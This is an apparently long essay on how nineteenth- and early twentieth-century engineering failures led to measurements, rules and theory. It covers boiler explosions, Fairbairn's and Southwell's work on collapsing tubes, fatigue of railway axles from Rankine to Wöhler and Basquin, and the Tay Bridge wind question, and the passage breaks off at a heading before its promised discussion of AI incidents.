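# How engineering failures and accidents have produced theory, and whether AI incidents can do the same

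## What it means for a failure to produce theory

An engineering failure happens when a structure or machine stops doing its job under conditions its makers expected it to survive, as when a boiler bursts, a bridge falls or an aircraft breaks up in the air. After some failures, investigators looked for the cause and researchers eventually developed a theory, meaning a general account of a mechanism that predicts cases nobody has seen yet. Fracture mechanics (the theory of when and how fast a crack grows) and aeroelasticity (the study of how airflow and a flexible structure act on each other) both have accidents in their early history, but it is harder to establish how much those accidents contributed.

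The question arises because engineers often built things that worked before they could explain them. People travelled behind steam boilers, over iron bridges and later in aeroplanes whose builders knew only roughly what load would make them fail. *Rankine's Manuals and the Disciplining of 'Engineering Science' in Nineteenth-century Britain* (Meade, 2015) recounts that the first engineering courses, at London and Durham in the 1830s and 1840s, met with apathy, although British engineering had a considerable international reputation by the middle of the century. Similarly, developers of neural networks today can train a system that works and still be unable to predict where it will go wrong.

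### Building without a theory

The oldest method, used by builders who had no real concept of force, is to copy what has stood. The Roman architect Vitruvius told builders to make the upper columns of a forum a quarter smaller than the lower ones, and the masons of the Gothic cathedrals had similar numerical rules. *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety* (Blockley, 1980) traces the masons' rules to trial and error, in which failures probably mattered more than successes. When the vault of Beauvais cathedral in France fell in 1284, the builders decided that the piers were too far apart and added more. Their successors built a 153-metre tower, which collapsed in 1573, four years after it was completed.

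Their rules of proportion worked anyway. Blockley, drawing on Jacques Heyman, an engineer who studied old masonry, explains that stresses in a stone arch are low, so its stability depends on its shape, which the rules governed. Proportion alone was not enough for iron structures, because their slender parts are stressed much closer to the material's limit.

Copying also goes wrong when the copier leaves out the feature that mattered. In July 1963 a nearly finished officers' mess at Aldershot, in southern England, collapsed. The contractor had supplied an established system of precast concrete parts. Builders had already used a similar system for multi-storey buildings, but those had load-bearing walls. The Aldershot building had light cladding instead, and its joints were too flexible to stop the frame from swaying. The Building Research Station, which investigated the collapse, advised designers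 to recheck every assumption when they use a system in a new type of building.

Relying on early theory was also unsafe. Galileo found that the bending strength of a beam fixed at one end, with breadth *b* and depth *d*, was proportional to *bd*²/2. The modern elastic calculation gives *bd*²/6, or *bd*²/4 for a beam that has yielded right through. A builder who trusted Galileo would have learned, correctly, to set a plank on its edge, but would have overestimated its strength by a factor of two or three.

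### Load, stress and strength

A load is any force that a structure has to carry: its own weight, a train, the wind, the pressure of steam. Stress is force per unit area inside the material, so a pull of 10 tons on a bar with a cross-section of 2 square inches produces a stress of 5 tons per square inch. Strain is the change in length that results, as a fraction of the original length. (Victorian engineers often wrote "strain" where an engineer would now write "stress", which makes their reports confusing to read.)

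Strength is the greatest stress a material can withstand without failing. Stiffness is the amount of load it takes to stretch or bend something by a given distance. A material can have one without the other. A nylon fishing line is strong for its thickness but stretches easily, while a glass rod hardly stretches before it snaps.

Stress spreads unevenly through a part with holes or corners. At the edge of a small round hole in a wide plate under tension, the stress rises to three times the average, so a plate that carries 5 tons per square inch overall carries about 15 beside the hole. Engineers call this a stress concentration, and a sharper notch makes it worse. Ductile metals such as wrought iron can yield slightly at that spot and pass some of the load to the surrounding metal, so one heavy load may do no harm. Brittle materials can't yield this way, and repeated loading may start a crack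 there even in a ductile metal. Engineers had been punching rivet holes in boilers and bridges for generations before Ernst Gustav Kirsch published the calculation for the round hole in 1898.

### Proof loads and the factor of safety

Thomas Telford's suspension bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales, which opened in 1826, shows how a careful engineer could rely on tests and arithmetic. Blockley reproduces the calculation from an account by Provis, Telford's resident engineer. Telford's experiments put the breaking stress of the iron at 27 tons per square inch. Each bar in the main chains had a cross-section of 3.25 square inches, so it would break at 27 × 3.25 = 87.75 tons. The chains contained five times the iron that theory required to hold up the bridge and its load, so the working load on each bar was 87.75 ÷ 5 = 17.55 tons.

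| Load on one bar of the Menai chains | Tons | Share of breaking load |
|---|---|---|
| Working load in the bridge | 17.55 | one-fifth |
| Proof load in the testing machine | about 35 | two-fifths |
| Bar stretches permanently | about 44 | half |
| Bar breaks | 87.75 | whole |

The factor of safety is the ratio of the load a part should be able to bear to the load it is expected to carry, here five. Proof loading is a separate step that tests the actual part under more load than it will carry in service. Telford's men pulled every bar to twice its working load, struck its side with a hammer while it was stretched, and looked for signs of fracture. The procedure identified bad bars without any explanation of why iron breaks. Provis thought a practical man would find an experiment "always more simple and satisfactory than theoretical deductions". Boiler makers did a similar test by filling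 a finished boiler with cold water and pumping it above its working pressure, and early aircraft builders did one by turning an aeroplane upside down and piling sand on its wings.

Engineers can learn from a proof load only about the kind of loading it imitates. The engineers of the Menai Bridge tested its bars singly under a steady pull, which could not have shown how the chains would move in a gale. Gales badly damaged the bridge in the year it opened, and the engineers had to brace the chains against each other to limit their movement.

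Engineers chose the safety factor mostly from experience. *Factors of safety* (2025), an engineer's essay, describes the choice using two spreads of uncertainty, one for the greatest load and one for the strength. If both are narrow, the designer can set them closer together, using a smaller factor, and keep the same level of safety. The load on a water tank, for example, has a narrow spread because no one can fill the tank past the top. The practice looks odd beside modern calculation, since *A history of the safety factors* (2011) remarks that engineers compute stresses to a precision of 0.01% and then add a margin of 50 to 100%.

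In the mid-nineteenth century, engineers disagreed about how much stronger a bridge should be than its heaviest load required. In *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact, Vibratory Action, and Long-Continued Changes* (1864), the ironmaster and engineer William Fairbairn recalled that some colleagues wanted a bridge to bear eight or ten times its heaviest load, while Isambard Kingdom Brunel was willing to work at a third or even two-fifths of the breaking load, a safety factor of 3 or 2.5. The Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railway safety, had limited the stress in wrought-iron bridges to 5 tons per square inch. Fairbairn could not find out what principle this limit was based on, and when someone asked the Board, it only restated the rule.

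So he tested a wrought-iron girder of 20-foot span. A water-wheel worked a lever that lowered a load onto the beam and lifted it off seven or eight times a minute, night and day. At a quarter of its calculated breaking load, and then at two-sevenths, the beam took a million changes of load with no visible damage. At two-fifths it broke after 5,175 more. Fairbairn had it repaired, and it bore over three million changes at a quarter of the breaking load, then failed after 313,000 at one-third. A factor of three, though enough for a single load, was therefore too little for a repeated one, but Fairbairn allowed that the earlier three million changes might have injured the beam. He concluded that the Board's 5 tons was ample. This confirmed a rule of unknown origin, but he wrote in the same paper that engineers still did not know what repeated loading did to iron.

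### Three ways to fail

A part breaks when its material separates, either under one overload or through a crack that grows under many smaller loads, as in the Comet airliners that broke up in flight in 1954. Buckling is the sudden sideways bending of a part in compression. A plastic ruler pressed between two hands, for example, bows out long before the plastic crushes. In self-excited vibration, a structure's own movement draws energy from a steady flow of air, so a small oscillation can grow until part of the structure fails. The most familiar example is the 1940 film of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

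These distinctions matter because a margin on the strength of the material protects mainly against breaking. According to course notes from the University of Western Australia, engineers may treat the factor of safety as a ratio of stresses only where stress rises in proportion to load, and in buckling it does not. Fairbairn and his collaborator Eaton Hodgkinson saw this when they loaded a model tube with a span of 75 feet in their tests for the tubular railway bridges at Conway and Menai. Cast-iron beams usually tore along the bottom, but the thin plates at the top of the tube buckled first. Better iron would have done little to prevent this, so the shape had to change. Fairbairn found that rectangular cells along the top resisted compression as well as a solid plate with about twice the metal. A designer also has to change the shape, the stiffness or the damping (the rate at which a structure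 loses the energy of its motion) to protect against self-excited vibration.

### What can follow a failure

New theory is the rarest result of a failure and the one people claim most readily. A rule such as "load no girder beyond a sixth of its breaking weight" can save many lives, but it is not theory, because an engineer cannot use it to work out how a different material or shape will behave.

A failure can also lead engineers to apply knowledge they already have. Investigators of the Ashtabula bridge in Ohio, which fell under a train in 1876, found that the ironwork was sound but the design was full of errors. Aldrich (1999) reports that the top chord, the member along the upper edge of the truss, had a factor of safety of 1.6 at a time when sound practice required at least five. The designer had not applied what engineers already knew. According to Blockley, the railroad commissioners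 of New York were worried about the state of their bridges in 1891 and had more than 2,500 of them checked by calculation, using ordinary elastic theory, which showed that many needed repair or rebuilding.

Failures can also produce measurements, tests and design rules. The collapse of Robert Stephenson's cast-iron girder bridge over the River Dee at Chester in 1847 led the government to appoint a commission on iron in railway structures. Its 1849 report contained what the National Railway Museum describes as a huge amount of technical analysis of different grades of iron. Meanwhile, railway companies propped up similar bridges and later replaced their girders.

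Other failures mainly expose how people organize work. In *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887), the American engineer George Vose estimated that at least forty bridges a year failed in the United States, and he argued that efficient inspection would easily have caught the defects behind nearly all the disasters. In Blockley's account, the 1959 collapse of the arena at Listowel, Ontario, involved similar lapses and revealed no new physics. The building inspector never examined the plans, because he assumed that the committee in charge knew more than he did. No one noticed that the roof trusses had arrived with a layer of timber missing, and the glue in some joints had set before the surfaces met.

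One accident can have several of these results, and they may come decades apart.

### When an accident deserves the credit

A theory that appears after an accident may not have been influenced by it. To support the claim that the accident led to the theory, a historian needs to know what had already been published, what the investigation found, who did and funded the later work, and whether the theory would have been developed anyway. The Dee Bridge collapse is a useful case to apply these questions to because its record is fairly complete.

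Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, reports the railway commissioners' view on 24 June 1847, the month after the collapse, that engineers had enough experience with cast iron under steady pressure but not under heavy weights passing at great speed. The commission that followed had the power to make experiments. Its members ran trains over two bridges and found that the girders bent one-seventh more under a load moving at 50 miles an hour than under the same load at rest. They also asked leading engineers what multiple of the greatest load a girder should bear before breaking, got answers from three to seven, and recommended six.

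But the commission mainly studied shock and vibration. Blockley reports the modern opinion that the Dee girder failed by instability, with its compressed upper flange bending sideways. If that is right, the inquiry produced valuable measurements and a cautious rule without identifying how the girder failed.

The state appointed the commission, and the Board of Trade later requested and paid for Fairbairn's fatigue tests. It is unclear whether the work would have happened without the accident. Fairbairn had already been observing cast-iron bars under constant load since 1837. The Open University's *Early disasters* reports that after the collapse Stephenson used only wrought iron for the Conway and Menai bridges and tested his materials more rigorously. But Fairbairn's trials of wrought-iron tubes for those bridges had begun in 1845, two years before the Dee girder broke, so the accident can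 at most have confirmed a change that was under way. There is a good case that the accident led to the measurements and the rule of one-sixth, but hardly any that it led to a theory.

The theory of reinforced concrete seems to have developed without a famous disaster. Joseph Monier built an arch bridge of the material in 1875, when no theory of it existed. Koenen published an elastic analysis in 1886, and by 1894 Coignet and de Tedesco had the elastic theory in nearly its modern form. Blockley's history mentions no collapse that prompted this work; builders were using and patenting the material, and experimenters were testing it. Theory can follow use within twenty years on commercial interest alone. Anyone who credits an accident with a theory therefore has to show that the accident changed when the theory appeared, who worked on the problem, or what question they asked.

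## Boiler explosions and broken railway axles, 1830 to 1915

Boilers and railway axles failed so often in the nineteenth century that engineers could compare hundreds of cases. Marten, chief engineer of a boiler insurance company in the English Midlands, counted 1,046 boiler explosions up to 1866, which killed 4,076 people (*Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, 1872). Experiments gradually showed that ordinary pressures and loads were enough to cause these failures, which many people had at first blamed on a hidden change in the steam or the iron.

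### Three explanations for a burst boiler

In the 1830s some engineers believed that steam in an overheated boiler broke up into hydrogen and oxygen, which exploded. Others blamed low water. They thought that plates above the waterline became red-hot, and that water splashing onto them flashed into steam faster than any valve could release it. The simplest explanation was that the steam pressure had exceeded what the boiler could bear.

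Marten thought the gas theory had arisen because people could not believe that steam pressure alone did so much damage. They overlooked the energy in the water. Water under pressure stays liquid well above its normal boiling point, and when the boiler's shell tears open, part of the water turns to steam at once and continues the destruction. *Steam*, a handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, quotes the American engineer Robert Thurston, who estimated that a cubic foot of water at 60 to 70 pounds per square inch holds about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder. He calculated that a plain cylindrical boiler at 100 pounds held enough energy to throw itself more than three and a half miles into the air.

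The best early experiments came from the United States, where steamboats were exploding several times a year. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts how they began. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis in February 1830, killing perhaps sixty people, Congress asked the Secretary of the Treasury, Samuel Ingham, to report on prevention. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and manufacturers, already had a committee on explosions, but it could afford only to send out questionnaires. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered it money. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist on the committee, estimated that the experiments would cost about $1,500. This was the first time the federal government paid for private research.

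The committee built a small glass boiler, in which its members could watch the water, and an iron one three feet long. To test the idea that a sudden flash of steam caused explosions, they added water to an overheated boiler. The steam pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. This counted against the flash as a general explanation, but low water was still dangerous. The committee found that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal that had no water against it. Scientific American later described how red-hot iron could become so weak that the steam forced its way through.

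The committee also drew off gas from an intensely heated boiler and found no explosive mixture. The gas theory had some basis in chemistry. Scientific American's *Explosion of an Air Chest* notes that red-hot iron splits water and frees hydrogen. But the iron keeps the oxygen, so the hydrogen can't burn until air gets in. Marten reports that a Leicester jury still accepted the theory in 1866, after an explosion he blamed on a manhole weakening the shell.

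To test the effect of excess pressure alone, the committee burst boilers in an abandoned quarry. Steamboat men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could cause an explosion. The committee raised the pressure gradually, and the boiler exploded just as destructively. Investigators no longer needed to look for a sudden event before every explosion, although the test did not show how often a gradual rise was the cause.

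Marten's records gave a better idea of that. He could assign a cause to 649 of his explosions:

| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Wear, corrosion or deteriorated plates and rivets | 145 |
| Excess pressure, as from a wedged or overloaded safety valve | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes | 119 |
| Low water, scale on the plates or bad setting over the fire | 114 |
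| Outside causes such as lightning | 9 |

He warned that many of the assigned causes were probably wrong, and the causes of another 397 explosions were too uncertain to classify. But the table suggests why no single remedy worked. A safety valve, for example, does little to protect a boiler that is too corroded to bear its normal pressure.

The Franklin Institute delivered its reports in 1836 and 1837, with recommendations on construction, maintenance and inspection. Congress ignored them until the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati in April 1838, and then passed an act that inspectors had almost no power to enforce. A stronger act followed in 1852. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1995) compares explosions and deaths with steamboat traffic. It finds that the 1852 act sharply reduced explosions at first, but that the risk from boilers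 per passenger-mile had already been falling steadily. It concludes that the government may have done more for safety by paying for research and spreading the results than by regulating.

### Why a boiler splits along its length

Engineers could already calculate the stress in a round boiler shell from simple statics. Take a cylinder with inner radius *r*, wall thickness *t* and length *L*, holding steam at a pressure *p* above that of the outside air. Imagine cutting it lengthwise into two half-pipes. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the area of the opening, which is *p* × 2*rL*. Two strips of metal, each with an area of *tL*, hold them together. The stress in the metal is therefore

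2*prL* ÷ 2*tL* = *pr*/*t*.

Engineers call this the hoop stress, because it acts around the shell like the pull in a barrel hoop.

Now imagine cutting the cylinder across, as one would slice a pipe. The steam pushes on the end with a force of *p* × π*r*², and a thin ring of metal with an area of about 2π*rt* resists it. The lengthwise stress is

π*r*²*p* ÷ 2π*rt* = *pr*/2*t*,

which is half the hoop stress.

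A common boiler of the 1850s was 7 feet in diameter, with plates three-eighths of an inch thick. At 50 pounds per square inch, the hoop stress is 50 × 42 ÷ 0.375 = 5,600 pounds per square inch, or 2.5 tons. The lengthwise stress is half that, 1.25 tons. William Fairbairn had found that boiler plate broke at 23 tons per square inch and that a joint with a single row of rivets had only 56 per cent of the plate's strength. If every joint were single-riveted, the boiler would split lengthwise, because the seams running along its length would tear at a steam pressure of about 258 pounds per square inch and the seams running around it at about 515.

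The formula also showed which seams were worth strengthening. A double-riveted seam had 70 per cent of the plate's strength, so double-riveting the lengthwise seams would raise the bursting pressure to about 322 pounds, while adding rivets around the circumference would not raise it.

### Fairbairn's flues

Many boilers also had flues, wide internal tubes that carried hot gases from the fire through the water. The steam pressed on the outside of these tubes. Engineers generally assumed that flues were stronger than the shell and that their length did not affect their strength.

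Fairbairn had investigated several fatal explosions, including one that, according to Grace's Guide, killed seven people at a Blackburn mill in 1853. He began to doubt the rule about flues while testing some large railway boilers. A 35-foot flue lost its shape at 97 pounds per square inch, while a 25-foot flue of similar construction held until 127. The Royal Society and the British Association asked him to find out why. *On the Resistance of Tubes to Collapse* (1858) describes how he sealed the ends of thin iron tubes, put each tube inside a strong cast-iron cylinder, and pumped water around it until it collapsed. A pipe let the air escape from inside the tube.

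| Tube 4 inches in diameter, plate 0.043 inch thick | Collapsing pressure (pounds per square inch) |
|---|---|
| 19 inches long | 137 and 170 |
| 38 and 40 inches long | 65 |
| 60 inches long | 43 |
| 60 inches long, with two rigid rings | 140 |

Doubling the length roughly halved the strength. The rings divided the longest tube into three short ones and made it about three times as strong. Fairbairn found much the same effect of length in tubes 6, 8, 10 and 12 inches across. An elliptical tube bore less than a third of the pressure that collapsed a round one of about the same weight. An overlapping joint, which made a tube slightly out of round, reduced its strength by about 30 per cent.

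From these results he fitted a formula for the collapsing pressure:

*P* = 806,300 × *k*^2.19 ÷ (*LD*),

where *P* is in pounds per square inch, the thickness *k* and the diameter *D* are in inches, and the length *L* is in feet. He applied it to a 7-foot boiler with a flue 30 feet long and 3 feet across, made of the same three-eighths plate as the shell. By his figures the shell would burst at 303 pounds, but the flue would collapse at about 87. He had listed 50 pounds as the safe working pressure for such a shell, so it had a factor of safety of six while its flue had less than two. He proposed riveting two stiff rings around the flue, which would make it nearly three times as strong for very little extra metal.

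A flue collapses by buckling. If the tube is slightly flattened, pressure from outside flattens it further, whereas pressure from inside would push it back towards a circle. Fairbairn's formula described the collapse without deriving it from the metal's elasticity, and he did not expect the formula to apply strictly to tubes longer than about 10 feet.

Engineers used the formula for tubes of all lengths anyway. Carman (1917), in *The Collapse of Short Thin Tubes*, reports that it remained the only one available for nearly fifty years, and that nobody seems to have repeated the experiments until he did in 1905. He found that beyond a certain critical length, added length did not weaken a tube. The old rule that length made no difference was therefore correct above that length, but it had misled boiler makers because their flues were shorter.

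The mathematics came from people who studied elasticity. The Cambridge mathematician George Bryan had derived a formula for long thin tubes,

*P* = 2*E*/(1 − ν²) × (*t*/*d*)³,

where *t* is the thickness and *d* the diameter in the same units, *E* is the stiffness of the material and ν measures how much it narrows when stretched. Length does not appear in it. Then in 1913 Richard Southwell, also at Cambridge, published a theory that covered short tubes as well.

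Southwell started from the shape of the collapsed tube. A long tube flattens into two lobes, a shorter one crumples into three, and a still shorter one into four. In simplified form, the pressure needed to produce *k* lobes in a tube of length *l* is

*P* ≈ *A*(*t*/*d*)(*d*/*l*)⁴/*k*⁶ + *Bk*²(*t*/*d*)³.

Here *k* is the number of lobes, not Fairbairn's thickness, and *A* and *B* are constants that depend on the material and how the ends are held. The first part comes from stretching the wall between its fixed ends, and the second from bending it around the circumference. More lobes mean less stretching but more bending. The tube collapses into the number of lobes that needs the least pressure.

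For a short tube with several lobes, one can treat *k* as continuous, and *P* is then lowest where *k*² is proportional to (*d*/*l*)(*d*/*t*)^½. Putting that back into the formula makes *P* proportional to *t*^2.5 ÷ (*l* × *d*^1.5). The collapsing pressure therefore varies inversely with length, as Fairbairn had found. His powers of thickness and diameter, which he fitted to hand-made tubes, were only approximate.

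Southwell could also estimate the length beyond which a longer tube would be no weaker. This critical length was proportional to the square root of *d*³/*t*, and Gilbert Cook of Manchester measured the constant as 1.73 for steel tubes. The flues in Fairbairn's railway boilers were 42 inches across and three-eighths of an inch thick, which gives a critical length of about 64 feet. A 35-foot flue was therefore still short enough to be weaker than a 25-foot one. Steel tubes collapsed at pressures about 30 per cent below Bryan's figure, probably because the metal had passed its elastic limit, as Southwell suggested.

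Fairbairn gave boiler explosions as the reason for his experiments, but the explosions influenced the theory less directly. Carman attributes the practical interest in short tubes after 1910 partly to the problem of spacing stiffening rings in boiler flues, but Southwell's paper concerned elastic stability in general.

### Inspection, insurance and the boiler code

Owners had little use for a better formula if nobody examined their boilers. Inspection associations were working in Britain by the 1850s, and the chief inspector of one attended Fairbairn's experiments. Insurance companies then had a financial reason to inspect boilers, because they had to pay for explosions. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company started in Connecticut in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and more than a thousand people died.

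Boiler inspectors also became early accident investigators. Marten wanted engineers to record the boiler's condition just before the explosion and where the first tear began, since everything after that tear was an effect of the explosion. At Wednesbury in 1862, the bottom of a large boiler came away all round. He traced the failure to an iron ring at the edge, which had bent up and down with every change of pressure until the bending cut through it.

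Inspectors could miss a crack of this kind. On 20 March 1905 an old boiler exploded in the Grover shoe factory at Brockton, Massachusetts, and shot up through the building, which collapsed and burned. Fifty-eight people died. The boiler had a lap seam, where one edge of the plate overlapped the other. An overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so each rise in pressure pushes it closer to a circle and bends the plate beside the joint. A crack had grown there, hidden under the overlap.

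Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules in 1907, and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers then faced the prospect of a different set of rules in each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911, and its first boiler code, the 1914 edition, appeared in 1915. It calculated the allowable pressure as

tensile strength × thickness × joint efficiency ÷ (radius × factor of safety).

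This is the hoop-stress formula rearranged, with an allowance for the strength of the lengthwise joint. The code required a factor of safety of at least five for new boilers. It also required butt joints for larger shells, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted cover strips, so that the shell stayed round. Fairbairn had recommended butt joints for flues in 1858. The code banned lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old from high-pressure service, which John Bowditch, a curator at the Henry Ford Museum, attributes to the slow growth of these cracks.

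The Grover explosion led to a standard that many states could adopt, based on mechanics that engineers had known for decades. It did not lead to a theory of the crack in the boiler, although railway engineers had by then been studying similar cracks for sixty years.

### Axles that broke without warning

On 8 May 1842 a crowded train was returning to Paris from a royal celebration at Versailles when an axle broke on the leading locomotive. The second locomotive and several carriages ran into it and caught fire. Railway staff had locked the carriage doors, as was usual in France, and at least fifty people died. Engineers already knew that axles that had been sound when new were breaking after a few years of normal use, and the accident drew public attention to the problem.

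The usual explanation was that wrought iron "crystallized" in service. New wrought iron has a fibrous texture, like wood, while a broken axle often showed bright, flat grains. Engineers supposed that years of vibration had turned the fibres into weak crystals.

In March 1843 William Rankine, a 22-year-old Scottish engineer, challenged the idea that axles broke because use had turned their fibrous iron crystalline. In *On the causes of the unexpected breakage of the Journals*, he pointed out that an axle that looked crystalline where it broke might have been so from the start. He then selected five broken axles from a large collection. They had run for two to four years, and the iron in all five was still fibrous. Each had broken at the sharp inner corner where the journal, the narrower part that turns in the bearing, joined the thicker body. A smooth crack had started all round the surface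 and worked inwards to an average depth of half an inch, until the remaining metal could no longer withstand the shocks.

Rankine blamed the abrupt change in thickness. He proposed forging the journal with a large curve at the shoulder, so that the fibres of the iron followed the surface without a break. To test this, he had several axles made with one end forged this way and the other the ordinary way. The ordinary ends broke at the first hammer blow, while the curved ends took between five and eight.

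This was good evidence for the curve but weaker evidence for his explanation. A hammer blow tests resistance to a single shock, whereas his axles had cracked slowly. He also thought the corner did harm by suddenly stopping the elastic movement of the fibres and the vibration of the iron's molecules. An engineer today would say the corner concentrates stress and the curve spreads it out, even in metals without fibres. Still, he had described the gradual growth of a fatigue crack and found where it started. Later builders generally adopted his conclusions, according to a biography from the University of St Andrews.

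It is hard to say how much the Versailles accident contributed. Rankine presented his paper ten months later, when the public was worried about axle failures, but the printed summary does not mention the accident. His evidence came from ordinary axles that railways had been collecting.

### Counting the loads

The commission on railway iron that followed the Dee Bridge collapse of 1847 tested the effect of repeated loading. At Portsmouth Dockyard, two army engineers, Henry James and Douglas Galton, used a rotating cam to repeatedly bend and release cast-iron bars. Bars bent to a third of the deflection at which a single load would break them were no weaker afterwards, but bars bent to half the breaking deflection broke in fewer than 900 repetitions. The commissioners found that a bar could break under a load it had already carried hundreds of times, but they did not measure how many repetitions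 bars survived at stresses between those two levels.

August Wöhler, who was in charge of rolling stock on a Prussian railway between Berlin and Breslau, made those measurements. In the late 1850s he began by measuring the loads that axles carried in service, using instruments fitted to carriages that recorded the greatest bending and twisting of an axle during a journey. He could calculate the stress from the bending, but he also had to know how often it occurred. The weight of a carriage bends its axle slightly, stretching the metal on one side and squeezing it on the other, and half a turn later the two sides have changed places. A 3-foot wheel turns about 560 times in a mile, so its axle goes through some 56 million of these reversals in 100,000 miles.

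Wöhler reproduced this in a machine. He fixed one end of a test axle to a rotating shaft, and a spring pulled on the free end as the axle turned. He repeated the test with a weaker pull on another axle of the same material, and counted the turns until each one broke. His final report, in 1870, includes this series for wrought-iron axles from the Phoenix company. He gave stresses in centners per square zoll, a Prussian unit; 320 of these is roughly 15 English tons per square inch.

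| Greatest stress (centners per square zoll) | Approximate tons per square inch | Turns before breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 15 | 56,430 |
| 280 | 13 | 183,145 |
| 240 | 11 | 909,810 |
| 200 | 9.5 | 4,917,992 |
| 180 | 8.5 | 19,186,791 |
| 160 | 7.5 | unbroken after 132,250,000 |

Cutting the stress by a quarter, from 320 to 240, made the axle last 16 times as long. At half the original stress, it did not break. Wöhler concluded that this iron could bear stress reversals indefinitely if the stress stayed below a certain limit. Engineers now call this limit the endurance limit, and aluminium alloys do not have a clear one.

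He also found that the range of stress mattered more than its peak. The same iron could apparently withstand unlimited repetitions of a cycle between a pull of 160 and a push of 160, between zero and a pull of 300, or between pulls of 240 and 440. The peak stress in the last case was nearly three times that in the first, but the metal survived because the stress varied less. A factor of safety based only on the heaviest load could not account for the range of stress.

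### The S-N curve and Basquin's law

Wöhler published his results as tables. Later engineers drew them as a graph, called the S-N curve, with stress (*S*) on the vertical axis and the number of cycles to failure (*N*) on the horizontal axis. To design an axle, an engineer estimates how many turns it will make, reads off the stress that would break it after that many, and chooses a lower stress. Even similar specimens can fail after widely different numbers of cycles, so the curve shows a typical life and a careful designer keeps the stress well below the curve.

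In 1910 the American engineer Olin Basquin showed that on logarithmic scales the sloping part of the curve is nearly a straight line. That makes it a power law:

*S* = *CN*^*b*,

where *C* and *b* are constants for the material, and *b* is a small negative number. Wöhler's results at 320 and 240 give *b* ≈ −0.10.

A small exponent means that a slight change in stress has a large effect on life. Suppose *b* is −0.1 and a designer cuts the stress by 10 per cent. Rearranging the law gives

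*N*₂/*N*₁ = (*S*₂/*S*₁)^(1/*b*) = 0.9^(−10) ≈ 2.87.

The part lasts nearly three times as long. Under the same law, a corner that raises the stress by 20 per cent reduces the life to 1.2^(−10), or about 16 per cent, of what it was. This is why Rankine's curve at the shoulder was so effective.

Wöhler's table also shows that the law fits only at stresses high enough to break the part. Starting from 56,430 turns at a stress of 320, an exponent of −0.1 predicts that the axle will break after 6.2 million turns at 200, and Wöhler counted 4.9 million. At 160 it predicts a break after about 58 million turns, but Wöhler's axle was still unbroken after more than twice that many. Engineers also have to test each new material to find its constants.

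Basquin's law therefore predicts a great deal but gives no mechanism. Smith and Hillmansen (2004), in *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles*, say that the earliest axle accidents prompted research that led to a "phenomenological understanding" of fatigue, meaning that engineers could reliably describe what happens but not explain why. A law for the growth of an individual crack came only after engineers began to study fatigue in aircraft.

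James Alfred Ewing and J. C. W. Humfrey found out where the cracks came from. At Cambridge in 1903, they polished and etched specimens of Swedish iron so that the crystals were visible under a microscope. They rotated each specimen under a bending load, as Wöhler had done, and stopped at intervals to examine the surface. Although the stress was well below the level at which a steady pull would stretch the iron permanently, fine dark lines appeared across some of the crystals, where layers of metal had slid over one another. With more reversals, the lines multiplied and broadened into bands, and some of the bands opened into cracks. The cracks then joined up from one crystal to the next until the specimen broke. The iron had consisted of crystals from the beginning, so it had not crystallized in service.

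## The Tay Bridge and the measurement of wind, 1879 to 1965

Wöhler could measure the load on an axle by fitting an instrument to the carriage, but bridge engineers of the same period had no comparable way to measure the load a gale puts on a bridge. Their figures for wind pressure ranged from 10 to 55 pounds per square foot, and some engineers left wind out of their calculations.

The first railway bridge over the Firth of Tay, at Dundee in Scotland, opened to passengers in June 1878. It was nearly two miles long, the longest bridge in the world. On the evening of 28 December 1879 a train from Edinburgh set out across it in a gale blowing almost at right angles to the track. The thirteen tallest spans, known as the high girders, fell into the river with the train inside them, and nobody survived. Investigators estimated from the tickets that 74 or 75 people had been on board, although only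 59 victims are known by name.

### What Bouch knew about wind

The designer, Thomas Bouch, had planned brick piers, but the bedrock was much deeper than the trial borings had shown. To save weight, he put the girders on towers of six cast-iron columns. Diagonal wrought-iron ties braced the columns against each other, and bolts held each tie to lugs, small projections cast in one piece with the column. He also lengthened the main spans from 200 feet to as much as 245, which saved the cost of a pier.

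In October 1869 Bouch had asked William Yolland, a railway inspector at the Board of Trade, whether he needed to consider wind on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet. Yolland replied that the Board did not take wind into account for such girders. His answer covered only the girders, not the towers under them, and the spans Bouch eventually built were longer than 200 feet. Tom Martin, an engineer who has studied the collapse for thirty years, reprints the letters in *Court of Inquiry Findings*.

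In 1873, when Bouch was planning a suspension bridge over the Firth of Forth, he got a second opinion from the Astronomer Royal, George Airy. Airy advised that wind might press on a small area with 40 pounds per square foot, but that 10 pounds was a reasonable average over a span of 1,600 feet. Bouch used the 10 pounds for the Tay, where the spans were less than a sixth as long. He had been more cautious earlier. *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages* notes that he allowed 30 pounds in an 1866 design for the Forth, and *Wind Theory*, another of Martin's pages, gives 20 for an early version of the Tay Bridge.

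The Board of Trade tested the finished bridge over three days of good weather. Banerjee, who edited extracts from the official reports for the Victorian Web, reproduces an account in which six coupled 73-ton locomotives crossed at 40 miles an hour and the girders bent only moderately. This tested whether the bridge could carry the weight of trains, but showed little about whether the towers could resist a sideways push. The inspector wrote, though, that he would like to see a train cross in a high wind.

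### Smeaton's rule

The best-known figures for wind pressure were 120 years old. The engineer John Smeaton had printed them in 1759, in a paper on water mills and windmills, and credited them to a friend named Rouse, who had experimented with a whirling arm that carried surfaces through still air. Later engineers condensed the table into a rule,

*P* = 0.005*V*²,

where *P* is the pressure in pounds per square foot on a flat surface facing the wind, and *V* is the wind speed in miles per hour. The speed is squared because a faster wind brings more air to the surface each second, and each pound of that air also pushes harder. The rule gives 12.5 pounds at 50 miles an hour and about 28 at 75. Smeaton warned that his figures were less certain for winds above 50.

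### The court of inquiry

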